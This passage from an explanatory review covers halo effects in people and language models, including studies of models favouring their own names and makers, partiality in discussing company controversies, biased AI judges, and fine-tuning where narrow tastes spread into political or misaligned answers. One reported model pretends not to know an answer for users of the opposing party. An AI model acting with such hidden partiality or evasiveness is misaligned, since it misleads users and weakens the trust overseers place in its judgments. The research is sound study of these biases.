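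This result is the easiest of these to defend as a reasonable inference. A voter who trusts a politician and hasn't studied a policy can sensibly treat the politician's support as evidence that the policy is good. That fits the finding that people who knew little about politics followed Trump more readily. The preference may not have spread at all, since a preference for a president is already largely a preference about policies. It may also have been a preference for Trump's party rather than for Trump. Barber and Pope concede that they can't separate his influence from his party's, because every elected official has a party label.

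People's feelings about a politician can affect how they judge things that have nothing to do with policy, such as the politician's dog. In an experiment published by YouGov (2012), the political scientist Michael Tesler showed 1,000 people a photograph of the Obamas' Portuguese water dog, Bo. He told half of them that it was Bo, and the other half that it was Splash, a dog of the same breed that had belonged to Senator Ted Kennedy. Tesler compared people who scored low and high on a survey measure of resentment toward Black Americans. When the dog was supposedly Obama's, the most resentful people were over 50 percentage points less likely to rate it favorably than the least resentful. When it was supposedly Kennedy's, the gap was under 20 points.

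It is hard to see this as a reasonable inference, since the photograph was the same and a president's race is not evidence about his dog. Some respondents may have used the question to express their opinion of Obama without feeling any differently about the dog. Obama and Kennedy also differed in more than race. Kennedy had died in 2009, and people may have had weaker feelings about a late senator's pet than about the sitting president's. The survey measured attitudes to Black people and not to Obama himself, so the claim that feelings about him carried over to the dog is plausible but remains an interpretation.

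Naming Obama as the dog's owner raised its ratings among people with favorable racial attitudes and lowered them among people with unfavorable ones. These effects roughly canceled out, so the average rating hardly depended on the owner, and someone who compared only the averages would have concluded that nothing had spread.

*The Spillover of Racialization into Health Care* (Tesler, 2012) reports a similar pattern. Racial attitudes had more influence on opinions about health care when the survey presented the proposals as Obama's. An inference from Obama's involvement is easier to justify here than with the dog, because knowing who wrote a plan helps in guessing what it contains. It's less clear that a respondent's racial attitudes should affect that guess.

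### Association or a changed judge?

Most of these results are examples of spread by association, because Peter's face had appeared with Paul's, the policies came with Trump's name, and the dog supposedly lived with the Obamas. The shape experiment includes both kinds of spread. Rating an ally as good with shapes is spread across qualities, because the judgment is still about the ally, while accepting the ally's answer about a particular shape is spread by association.

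None of these experiments found that liking one person changes judgments of unrelated strangers or objects, but most of them couldn't have. Walther compared Peter's face with another face that the same student had rated. If the liked face had made the student kinder to everyone, both ratings would have risen and the difference between them would have stayed the same. Barber and Pope asked the same people questions that mentioned Trump and questions that didn't, so a general shift wouldn't have shown up in their comparison either. In the YouGov survey, everyone rated the Clintons' Labrador, Buddy, before seeing Obama's or Kennedy's name, so those ratings couldn't show whether the name affected judgments of an unrelated object.

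Walther did point out that the liking spread only to faces linked to the liked one. In the first experiment, ratings of the neutral comparison faces tended to fall. This is slight evidence against a general change in how the students judged faces, though they may have tired of seeing the same faces, which could have hidden a small general rise in ratings. A proper test would need a separate group of people who never saw a liked face, and unrelated strangers for both groups to rate. Without such a test, these experiments provide essentially no evidence that liking one person changes how people judge in general, and very little against it.

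## Do language models show a halo effect without being trained to favor anyone?

Language models are easier to test for a halo effect than people are. Asch needed separate groups of students to hear "warm" and "cold", but a researcher can give one model both descriptions in separate conversations, with nothing carried over from one to the next. Researchers usually ask the model to rate a person, then ask again after adding a good or bad quality that shouldn't affect the rating. The average difference between the two ratings is the halo effect.

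None of the researchers in the studies below trained a model to favor anyone. The models' developers may have done so, and they publish too little about their training to rule it out. This possibility matters a great deal when a model is asked about its own developer, but probably not much when it rates a stranger's résumé.

An early large study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 pairs of questions per bias. It usually scored a pair by dividing the difference between the two answers by the larger one, so ratings of 6 and 4 would give 0.33. The models' halo scores averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, while random answers scored −0.02. Those models are now obsolete, and later studies have found that the size of the effect depends heavily on what the researchers add.

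### Hobbies, backers and court cases

In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) gave eight text models résumés for jobs at an invented startup, sometimes with a paragraph about a hobby such as hiking or baking. Each model answered ten questions about the applicant's competence, and the researchers added up the ratings. For most models, a hobby changed the total by about a point or less. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 in the study showed a reverse halo. Every hobby lowered its total, and baking lowered it by 4.7 points. A larger version rated applicants slightly higher for every hobby. But a hobby isn't clearly a good quality, so this was a fairly mild test.

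Kim and colleagues also defined the halo effect more strictly than most. They measured how far a model's written reasons strayed from the résumé, and counted a halo only if this straying statistically accounted for the whole change in the score. That excludes some large changes, such as the 4.3 points that an image of the applicant in an office added to one model's total. The definition also relies on the model's stated reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson's students gave sincere reasons that were mostly wrong.

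A famous name can have a larger effect than a hobby. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test in which a language model rated a company's business model after reading that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel or someone called Saeid Kazemi backed it. The ratings were 13.2 percentage points higher with Musk's name than with Kazemi's, and 12.7 points higher with Thiel's. This resembles the Grok episode, since Musk's reputation spread to a business linked to him. The higher ratings may be partly reasonable, because an experienced investor's support is some evidence that a business is good. The test also did not include a version that named no backer, so some of the gap could be a penalty for an unfamiliar name.

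Prestige doesn't always help. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gave five models invented court cases, repeating each version 10 times, and compared the results with earlier studies of people.

- In a discrimination case, the models made a prestigious company pay between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much as an ordinary one. The human figure was three times.
- In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year longer than a receptionist. For three other models the gap was about three months or less, in either direction. People gave the doctor eight months longer.
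- In a murder-trial-style question about the chance of a death sentence, an expert witness from Yale instead of Ohio State lowered the rating by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10. In people the difference was 1.5 points.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in the last two cases.

Liu concludes that the models' halo effects were somewhat weaker than people's. But in the first two cases, prestige made the punishment heavier. That may be because a prestigious company can afford to pay more, or because a doctor who steals from patients has betrayed more trust. Neither would be a halo effect in the usual sense. The third case is closer to one, but the expert testified that the defendant was fit to stand trial, which isn't clearly a reason for or against a death sentence. Ten runs are also too few when one model's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

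### Faces and necklaces

Researchers can test models that read images with the beauty filters they have used on people. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of 462 people, with and without a filter, to seven freely available models. In 33 of the questions, the model had to choose between a good quality and its opposite, such as trustworthy or untrustworthy. On average, the filter detectably changed the answers to more than 90% of these questions, nearly always toward the good quality.

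That percentage counts the questions with a detectable difference but doesn't measure how large the difference was. With so many faces, even a small difference is detectable. The models also couldn't answer "I can't tell", which is the sensible response to a photograph of a stranger with a neutral expression.

Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, tested newer models with a necklace that cost $2.43. Four photographs showed it with formal clothes in a wood-panelled room, at a party, with casual clothes in a recycling yard, and lying flat with nobody in the picture. Four models estimated its price about ten times for each photograph. The table gives each average estimate as a multiple of the same model's estimate for the necklace lying flat.

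| Model | Formal | Party | Recycling yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The formal clothes raised every model's estimate, but otherwise the models disagreed. GPT-5.6 gave its highest price in the party scene. Grok 4.5 gave higher prices whenever someone was wearing the necklace, and the difference between its formal and recycling-yard prices could be due to chance. When Lee described the scenes in words, all six models she tested priced the necklace 2.2 to 3.9 times as high in the formal scene as in the recycling yard. The descriptions also gave the wearer different earrings, which may account for some of that difference.

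A jeweler might reasonably do the same, since people in tailored blazers probably do own more expensive jewelry, and a model that sees one photograph can't tell that the necklace is the same in all of them. When Claude Fable 5 saw the formal and recycling-yard photographs in one conversation, its price for the formal one fell from 3.3 to 1.5 times its price for the other, though it never recognized the necklaces as identical. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's students, it acknowledged the influence, agreeing in all 24 conversations where Lee asked that different clothes would have changed its estimate. But it had already learned the true price by then, so its agreement is weak evidence that it could identify what had influenced it.

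### Telling a model that it is a different one

With a necklace or a famous investor, it is hard to tell a halo effect from a sensible guess. Experiments on models' preferences for themselves avoid much of this problem, because researchers can change which model a model identifies as without changing what it judges.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) gave models a list of strongly positive and negative words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked them to write one of two names after each. A model's score is the share of words it sorted in its own favor, so 50% means no preference. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, tested on their public websites, scored between 87% and 98% against their rivals.

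The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, the connection that lets other programs use a model, where its scores were 51% and 53%. The likely reason is that the website's system prompt names the model, while the API version had no such line and apparently couldn't identify itself. When the researchers added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, its scores rose to 94% against Gemini and 91% against Claude. When the line identified it as the rival model instead, it sorted nearly every word in the rival's favor.

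Lehr and colleagues then repeated the task with the names of the companies and their chief executives. The first number in each cell of the table is the share of words that favored the model's real side when the researchers correctly told it which model it was. The second is the share that did so when they told it that it was the rival.

| Model and rival | Model's name | Company | Chief executive |
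|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 94% → 0% | 98% → 10% | 38% → 9% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 91% → 0% | 91% → 8% | 80% → 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 99% → 56% | 85% → 44% | 96% → 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 90% → 12% | 74% → 13% | 97% → 96% |

We can calculate a rough spread ratio from these figures, using the false identity in place of a matched control. The change for the company divided by the change for the model's name is between 0.78 and 0.95, so most of the preference spread to the company. For the chief executives, the ratio is only 0.02 to 0.31. The models' existing opinions seem to have mattered more there. Even as ChatGPT, GPT-4o favored Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Gemini already favored Pichai so strongly that its score could hardly rise.

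The percentages don't reliably measure how strong the preference is. The task forces a choice for every word, so a model with only a slight preference could sort nearly all of them the same way.

Mentioning a name wasn't enough to make the model favor it. When the researchers used the prompt "You are not ChatGPT", it didn't produce the same preference for ChatGPT and often strengthened the preference for the other model. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased also made little difference, so the researchers concluded that the models weren't merely playing a role. This second conclusion is less convincing, because a model could play ChatGPT as a character who tries to be fair and still likes ChatGPT.

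### Hiring, software and medical advice

Word lists differ greatly from real decisions, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three decisions. The first was about an applicant for a marketing job who praised one model and was dismissive of another. The other two were about security software and a hospital chatbot, each built on one of the two models. The researchers varied which model the applicant praised or the product used, and which model they told the one giving advice that it was. For every combination, each model answered four questions about the applicant or product 240 times, using a seven-point scale.

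When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it rated the hospital chatbot's safety 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When they told it that it was Gemini, it gave 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini. Its ratings of the applicant changed less with the identity it was given. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to the applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12.

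In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the judge gave a reliably higher rating to the option that matched its supposed identity. GPT-4o did so every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent, and when judging as itself, it rated a Claude-based chatbot as slightly safer than a Gemini-based one. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point, but they could still decide between two similar applicants. They are also hard to defend as reasonable inferences, because telling GPT-4o that it is Gemini gives it no information about whether a hospital chatbot is safe.

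Favoring one's own name is different from favoring one's own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by the same five models. The models tended to prefer model-written text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of names by asking coding agents to grade answers that were all written by one model but labeled with the names of several. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled Claude Opus 3 than to ones labeled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. All the agents also gave higher grades to answers labeled with the names of more capable models, which is a halo effect from reputation. A label is some evidence of quality, but it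 should count for little once the grader can read the answer.

Real comparisons between AI systems give a more mixed picture. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared AI judges with human voters. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet favored their own company's systems more than the voters did, while its Haiku rated them lower. A judge called Luna showed no preference for its own provider but strongly favored Anthropic's systems. Some of these gaps could be due to errors by the voters.

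### Bad news about the company

In *Corporate Loyalty*, a preregistered audit, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models discuss their makers' controversies more gently than other companies'. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories and asked 25 kinds of question about them, such as whether the story was accurate or justified a boycott. Other AI models graded how favorable each answer was on a five-point scale.

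Some models judge everything more gently, and some stories are worse than others, so a simple average could mislead. Finke and Casper adjusted for both and estimated how much more favorably each company's models treated their own company. A score of 1 would mean the most favorable possible answers about the model's own company and the least favorable about all the others. xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. On the five-point scale, that is about 0.6 of a point for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's models all scored close to zero, and the differences from zero could be chance.

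One of the stories was about Grok consulting Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When the researchers asked how a user should respond, Grok 4.3 advised changing nothing and counted xAI's openness and speed in the company's favor. They picked this answer because it was unusually favorable, so it isn't typical. Anthropic's models showed a subtler pattern. A keyword search for doubts that a story was real flagged 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies.

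The grading models showed no detectable bias toward their own companies, so they probably didn't create the result. The near-zero scores for some companies are harder to interpret. None of the 25 questions included the model's identity, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models in the audit, had trouble identifying itself in Lehr and colleagues' tests. It might have been less critical of Google if it had been told that Google made it.

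Other tests have found large differences between models from different companies. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, while mentioning an investment the user was considering. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers had developed most of their tests on Claude, which may have made its biases easier to find. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that some models favor their makers' services when writing code and others avoid them.

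The audit doesn't establish why the four companies' models were partial. A company might deliberately train its model to protect the company's reputation, or might do so by accident, for example by training it on employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop this goal by itself. If a company trained the partiality directly, the preference hasn't spread, because it was for the company from the start.

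### Copied, inferred or a general impression?

Models learn from human writing and human ratings, so they may copy the human halo effect. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people ranked AI-made pictures higher when the faces were more attractive, and that models trained to predict people's choices acquired the same bias. Training an image generator on those preferences then made its faces more attractive and less varied. Developers also train chatbots on human comparisons, so halo effects in text could plausibly spread the same way.

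But in Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues' (2026) *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, models rated appealing people higher than human raters did, and unappealing people lower. The profiles described qualities that bear on how appealing someone is, so the models exaggerated a judgment but didn't necessarily show a halo effect. The result suggests that a model can show a human tendency more strongly than people do.

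Alternatively, models may infer one quality from another because the two really are correlated. This could explain much of the effect of Musk's backing or a formal blazer, but not why GPT-4o's judgment of a hospital chatbot depended on which model it took itself to be.

A model might also form a general impression that raises or lowers every rating. The beauty-filter results fit this fairly well, because the filter affected nearly all the qualities, whereas Eagly and colleagues found that attractiveness made almost no difference to people's judgments of integrity. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) offers some evidence of impressions inside models. Researchers could read signs of warmth and competence from the internal activity of three small models as they processed users' messages, and these signs predicted the quality of the replies. That is only a correlation, and friendly messages may just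 be easier to answer well. A single general impression fits poorly with the hiring study, where irrelevant text affected ratings of experience and communication more than education, which was fairly clear from the résumé.

A better test could use the earlier example of an employer judging someone's budgeting, cooking and accent. A researcher could tell a model about the person's success in business, and a higher rating for even the accent would suggest a general impression. A model that copies people should also copy their exceptions to the halo effect, such as the belief that attractive people are vain.

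Even that test would miss a change in the model doing the judging. In all of these experiments, something in the prompt causes the halo, which disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a preference learned in fine-tuning is present in every conversation.

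## What happened when models were trained on a narrow preference?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to prefer one person, real or fictional, and then measured its judgments in domains the training didn't cover, such as grading essays. In the closest work on named people, researchers used normal-looking text to pass a favorable attitude toward Ronald Reagan or Joseph Stalin from one model to another. They studied when the attitude transfers, not whether it affects unrelated judgments.

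The available evidence comes from models that learned to prefer something other than a person, such as a sports team, a kind of music or a brand. These experiments can show whether a narrow preference changes unrelated answers, and sometimes by how much. It's less clear what they imply about a preference for a person. A famous person has many more associations than a fruit does, which could make the preference spread further. But a model has already learned a lot about a famous person, and a few hundred training examples may not change much of that.

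### Favorite teams and political opinions

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the freely available model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Every training example was a question about the model's favorite sports team, answered with only a team's name. One version was trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern version would become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal.

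The test had nine preregistered questions, such as how much the model supported gay marriage or the Republican Party on a scale from 0 to 9. Terry recorded the probability each model gave each number. The original model put more than 95% of the probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned versions spread the probability much more widely, and on some questions the center of their answers moved by several points. Both often gave 0 for their support of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, where the original gave 5. Both expressed more support than the original for the right to bear arms, but also for abortion. The two versions resembled each other on most questions, and neither leaned clearly left or right.

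The two new versions are fairly good matched controls for each other, because they learned from the same question and the same kind of answer, and only the region differed. Comparing them suggests that preferring Southern teams had little or no effect on the model's politics. Both versions' politics do seem to have changed a lot from the original model's, but the cause was probably something that both sets of training had in common.

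Terry suggests two possible explanations. The new versions may have learned to voice opinions in general, including political ones, because every training example directly answers a question about preferences, whereas the original model usually says that it is an AI without personal opinions. Or training may have made them less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their more radical ratings, they often contradicted themselves or changed the subject, and one explanation of an abortion rating brought up taco ingredients. Incoherence can easily look like a change of opinion here, because the original model gave gay marriage a 9 with near certainty and a noisier model's rating can only move down.

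A third version trained on preferences with no political content, such as favorite colors, would have helped to separate these explanations. Woodruff used a similar control in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*. After training on unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 15.9% of unrelated questions on average. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, had a notably smaller effect. The result also held for the model that Terry used. In that experiment, at least, the effect depended on which preferences the model learned, so learning to voice preferences can't have been the whole cause.

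### From music to health and daily life

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) provides the best evidence that a taste can spread to unrelated judgments. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on the same 150 open-ended questions about music, but with different answers. The speaker is a snob about classical music in one set and enjoys all kinds of music in the other. The researchers then asked both versions about subjects that never came up in training, and an AI judge scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

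The table gives the change from the original GPT-4.1 for some of these subjects. The two versions are matched controls for each other, so we can calculate a spread ratio for each subject by dividing the gap between the versions on that subject by the gap on new music questions.

| Subject | Classical version | Popular version | Gap | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New music questions | −0.16 | +0.16 | 0.32 | |
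| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.16 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| Daily life | −0.17 | +0.17 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Criminal justice | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Health and medicine | −0.01 | +0.16 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Food and drink | −0.02 | +0.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Environment | +0.08 | +0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The average ratio is about 0.59 for ten broad subjects, such as health and criminal justice, and about 0.74 for eight everyday ones, such as daily life and food. These large ratios describe the spread of a political lean, because the judge scored how left-wing or right-wing the music answers sounded, not how strongly the model had come to prefer classical music. That preference may have changed by far more than 0.16, in which case a ratio based on it would be smaller.

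The pattern is also inconsistent across subjects. The classical version moved to the left on the environment but didn't detectably change on health or criminal justice, where most of the gap came from the popular version.

Graham and colleagues trained another pair on 100 casual questions with answers that fit American political stereotypes. One version preferred country music, and the other preferred hip-hop, pop and indie. This pair behaved more consistently. The country version moved right on all ten broad subjects, by 0.11 to 0.32, and the hip-hop version moved left on all ten, by 0.10 to 0.20. Neither changed detectably on food and drink. The researchers also asked eight open questions that didn't invite extreme views, such as "What do you think about immigrants?" A judge classed 51% of the country version's answers as extreme, compared with 6% of the hip-hop version's and none of the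 original's.

But the training answers about music also contained a little cultural politics. When asked what to play for children, the country version learned to recommend Johnny Cash and Willie Nelson and to add that their lyrics "aren't filthy". This may be why training on music moved political answers in opposite directions while training on sports teams didn't, since Terry's training answers contained team names and no reasons. The two experiments also used different models, so this is only a guess.

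For economics, which is already a political subject, the researchers had a proper neutral control. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 questions. Even the balanced version moved about 0.05 to the right on the ten broad subjects. Relative to the balanced version, the right-leaning version changed by 0.19 on new economics questions and by 0.15 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio for the left-leaning version was 0.82. Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, which suggests that training hadn't simply disturbed all of the model's answers.

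The AI judge could have had political biases, so Graham and colleagues also made the models choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, with no judge involved. The economics results held up. On Gemma 3, a smaller model, the popular-music version moved left on both tests. The classical version moved right when it had to choose between options, but its written answers didn't change detectably. So the effect of musical taste probably isn't limited to GPT-4.1, though it is less reliable than it might appear from the table.

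### Is a prompt enough?

The halo effects in the previous section came from something in the prompt. Graham and colleagues tested whether a prompt could have the same effect as fine-tuning. They showed the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to continue with the same style and values on all topics.

For left-leaning economics, the prompt reproduced most of the effect. It moved answers on criminal justice by 0.18, compared with 0.19 after fine-tuning. For right-leaning economics, the prompt worked only on economics questions. It moved answers to new ones 0.21 to the right, nearly as far as the 0.26 from fine-tuning. On criminal justice, it moved answers 0.07 to the left, while fine-tuning moved them 0.28 to the right. The researchers checked this with five different draws of the examples, so an unlucky selection probably doesn't explain it.

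The difference may come from GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean, which a few examples in a prompt can't easily overcome. In any case, a developer who tried some examples in a prompt and saw no spread couldn't conclude that training on them would be safe.

### How much would any training have changed?

The balanced economics version changed even though nobody intended it to. Hunter, Terry and colleagues measured this sort of unintended change more systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and willingness to take risks, in three models, using prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After each attempt, they measured all the traits. Across 237 successful attempts, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as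 the intended one (median ratio 0.27).

That ratio compares each model with its untrained self, so it includes changes that any training would have caused. To estimate that effect, Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on three sets of similar-looking examples that taught nothing in particular. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, this control training moved traits about half as much as the typical spillover from training on a specific trait. We can't correct for this by cutting 0.27 in half, because the two kinds of change sometimes point in opposite directions. But a ratio of 0.27 reported without a control could largely reflect the effects of fine-tuning itself.

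The rest of the spillover depends on what the model learned, but in ways that are hard to guess. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, although cooperative traits in people would predict the opposite. Correlations between human traits predicted each model's spillover only weakly, with a correlation of 0.32, while the other two models' results predicted it much better, at 0.71. Models therefore seem to resemble one another in this respect more than they resemble people, so findings on the human halo effect may not apply to them.

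The 24 traits are broad dispositions, and some are closely related, like power-seeking and self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. So 0.27 is at best a rough guide to the effect of a preference for a person.

### Favoring people who like the same fruit

A preference can also affect how a model treats the people it talks to. Researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 4,000 examples in which the system prompt gave the model a favorite fruit and the user either liked or disliked that fruit. When users gave opinions on politics or research on language technology, the model in these examples agreed with those who shared its taste and contradicted the others.

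The model learned the rule for fruit. The researchers then replaced fruit with film genres and asked about philosophy instead of politics, and the fine-tuned model's treatment of the two kinds of user no longer differed detectably from the original model's. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell which one kept the model from applying the rule. It might well have applied the rule to films if the questions had still been about politics.

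In another version of the experiment, the model disagreed in three quarters of the training examples. It failed to learn the rule and agreed less with everyone. Its agreement rate fell from 83.5% to 69% for users who shared its taste in films, and from 72% to 67% for users who didn't. Something similar could happen in an experiment where person A wins every comparison. Comparison with a control model that has no preference wouldn't show whether the lopsided data had changed the judge, but comparison with one that always prefers person B might.

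The same group trained a model to help users who shared its taste in fruit and to become evasive with those who didn't. This carried over slightly to politics. When the prompt said that the model supported the Democrats and the user was a Republican, the model claimed not to know which of four numbers was the smallest prime ending in 5. The effect disappeared when the prompt described a typical Republican without using the word. The researchers judged this by reading examples and didn't count how often it happened.

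In all of these experiments, the prompt gave the model its liking for a fruit, and the training taught it how to treat people who disagreed. The weak results are therefore evidence that this trained way of treating people doesn't generalize far. They provide little evidence about whether a trained liking for apples would.

### Preferences that the text never states

Training data can convey a preference without anyone stating it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used short stories in which one person helps another with either a spreadsheet or an emotional problem. The dialogue is equally helpful in every version, but the narration hints at what the helper enjoys. In one story the helper's fingers settle on the keyboard like a pianist's, and in another they stop mid-keystroke. The paper reports that a model fine-tuned on 4,000 stories whose helpers seemed to dislike spreadsheets became less likely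 to choose spreadsheet tasks for itself.

Both the stories and the test were about spreadsheets, so the preference stayed within the same subject. But the model had never seen anyone make such a choice, and it applied a fictional human's attitude to its own work. An unstated preference can evidently carry over to a quite different setting.

People's ratings of ordinary conversations seem to convey much less. In another experiment, researchers took chats rated by people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, leaving out chats about values or controversial subjects. They used preference optimization to train a separate model on each country's ratings, with about 600 pairs of answers per country. Then they compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

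If the models had picked up their raters' opinions, each should have matched its own country best. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the others, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, and all four differences could be due to chance. The ratings had only a slight effect on style. The American model used more colons and the British model more question marks, but a program using 22 such features could tell their writing apart only 53% of the time. This is weak evidence against spread, because the researchers used a very small model, with half a billion weights, and people within one country disagree about so much that there may have been little shared preference to learn.

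The experiment that comes closest to involving one person trained GPT-4.1 on text in Donald Trump's style. A researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace so that they sounded like Trump's tweets. The texts were still about evolution, and GPT-4o-mini rated almost all of them politically neutral. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. Mixing in an equal amount of Wallace's original prose reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

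Training a model on text in one person's manner can change its opinions on subjects the text never mentions. But the model learned to sound like Trump, and the questionnaire doesn't measure whether its opinion of him also improved. Trump is best known for politics, so this is a fairly easy case of spread by association. Questions about cooking would have been a harder test. The same model also wrote the texts and checked them for neutrality, so it could have missed political hints it had written into them.

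### From ketchup to pesto

Preference optimization can change choices that rarely appear in its training data. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. When he asked them to name a brand of running shoe, they usually said Nike. When he asked for recommendations and then which one they would pick, the most common answer was Brooks. The pick differed from the named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. For example, DuckDuckGo replaced Google, and Stumptown replaced Starbucks.

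To find out where this preference comes from, Parikh tested three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. He gave each copy a list containing both brands and measured the share of probability that went to the one models usually pick. Supervised fine-tuning changed this share by a few points in either direction. Preference optimization then raised it in all three models, by 24 points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3 8B.

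The training data contain almost nothing that would teach these choices directly. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used to train OLMo 3, looking for requests for advice in the 26 categories. In three cases, the answer marked better recommended the brand that models usually pick, and in one case the other answer did. Associations elsewhere in the data could still have contributed, and the models had some of them before any fine-tuning. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, while it completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10.

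The same change also affected choices that didn't involve brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% in the base model, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimization. The probability of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

Terry and Graham started with a narrow preference and looked for broad effects, whereas Parikh's models were trained through preference optimization on comparisons about many subjects. Those models probably acquired a general standard for what makes an answer better, and Brooks and pesto happened to meet it. No preference for pesto spread to running shoes. We also can't calculate a spread ratio, because there is no trained domain to divide by. The result suggests that if a model prefers one person, the cause may not be any training example that mentions that person.

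Parikh suspects that the standard comes from the AI models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu, and preference optimization moved Tulu's picks 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14 points. He had to get those recommendations from a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. A similar test on the two OLMo models, using a model that had written many of the preferred answers, found no detectable movement.

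*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this route more plausible. When a judge model's context mentioned a particular animal, the judge's scores shifted even on text that couldn't name the animal, and training on those scores could pass the bias to another model. The direction of the shift depended mainly on which animal was mentioned, and its size mostly on the attitude expressed toward the animal. Some effects that seem to come from a preference may therefore come from the mention alone.

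Parikh's evidence about the training stage has weaknesses too. All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their recipe. The 24-point change in OLMo 3 7B is a change in probabilities. In a related test, the model's actual answers hardly changed after preference optimization. It picked the usual answer 34% of the time before and 36% after, then 42% after a later round of reinforcement learning.

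### The maker's assistant and the maker's other products

One preference in Parikh's survey did stay narrow. When he asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models did so in 15%. Models didn't favor their makers' other products as well, though we would expect them to if a preference for the assistant spread by association. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. This comparison matters because models in general lean toward DuckDuckGo and Firefox, and Google's leaned that way even more.

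Results differ for other kinds of question. In Lehr and colleagues' word-sorting task, most of GPT-4o's preference for its own name carried over to its company. In Finke and Casper's audit of company controversies, Grok 4.20 was the most partial single model, scoring 0.183 compared with 0.031 for GPT-5.5. But the browser result is the better test of spread, because a company may train its model to protect the company's reputation without training it on which browser to recommend.

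## Do a model's judgments of unrelated things share one internal scale?

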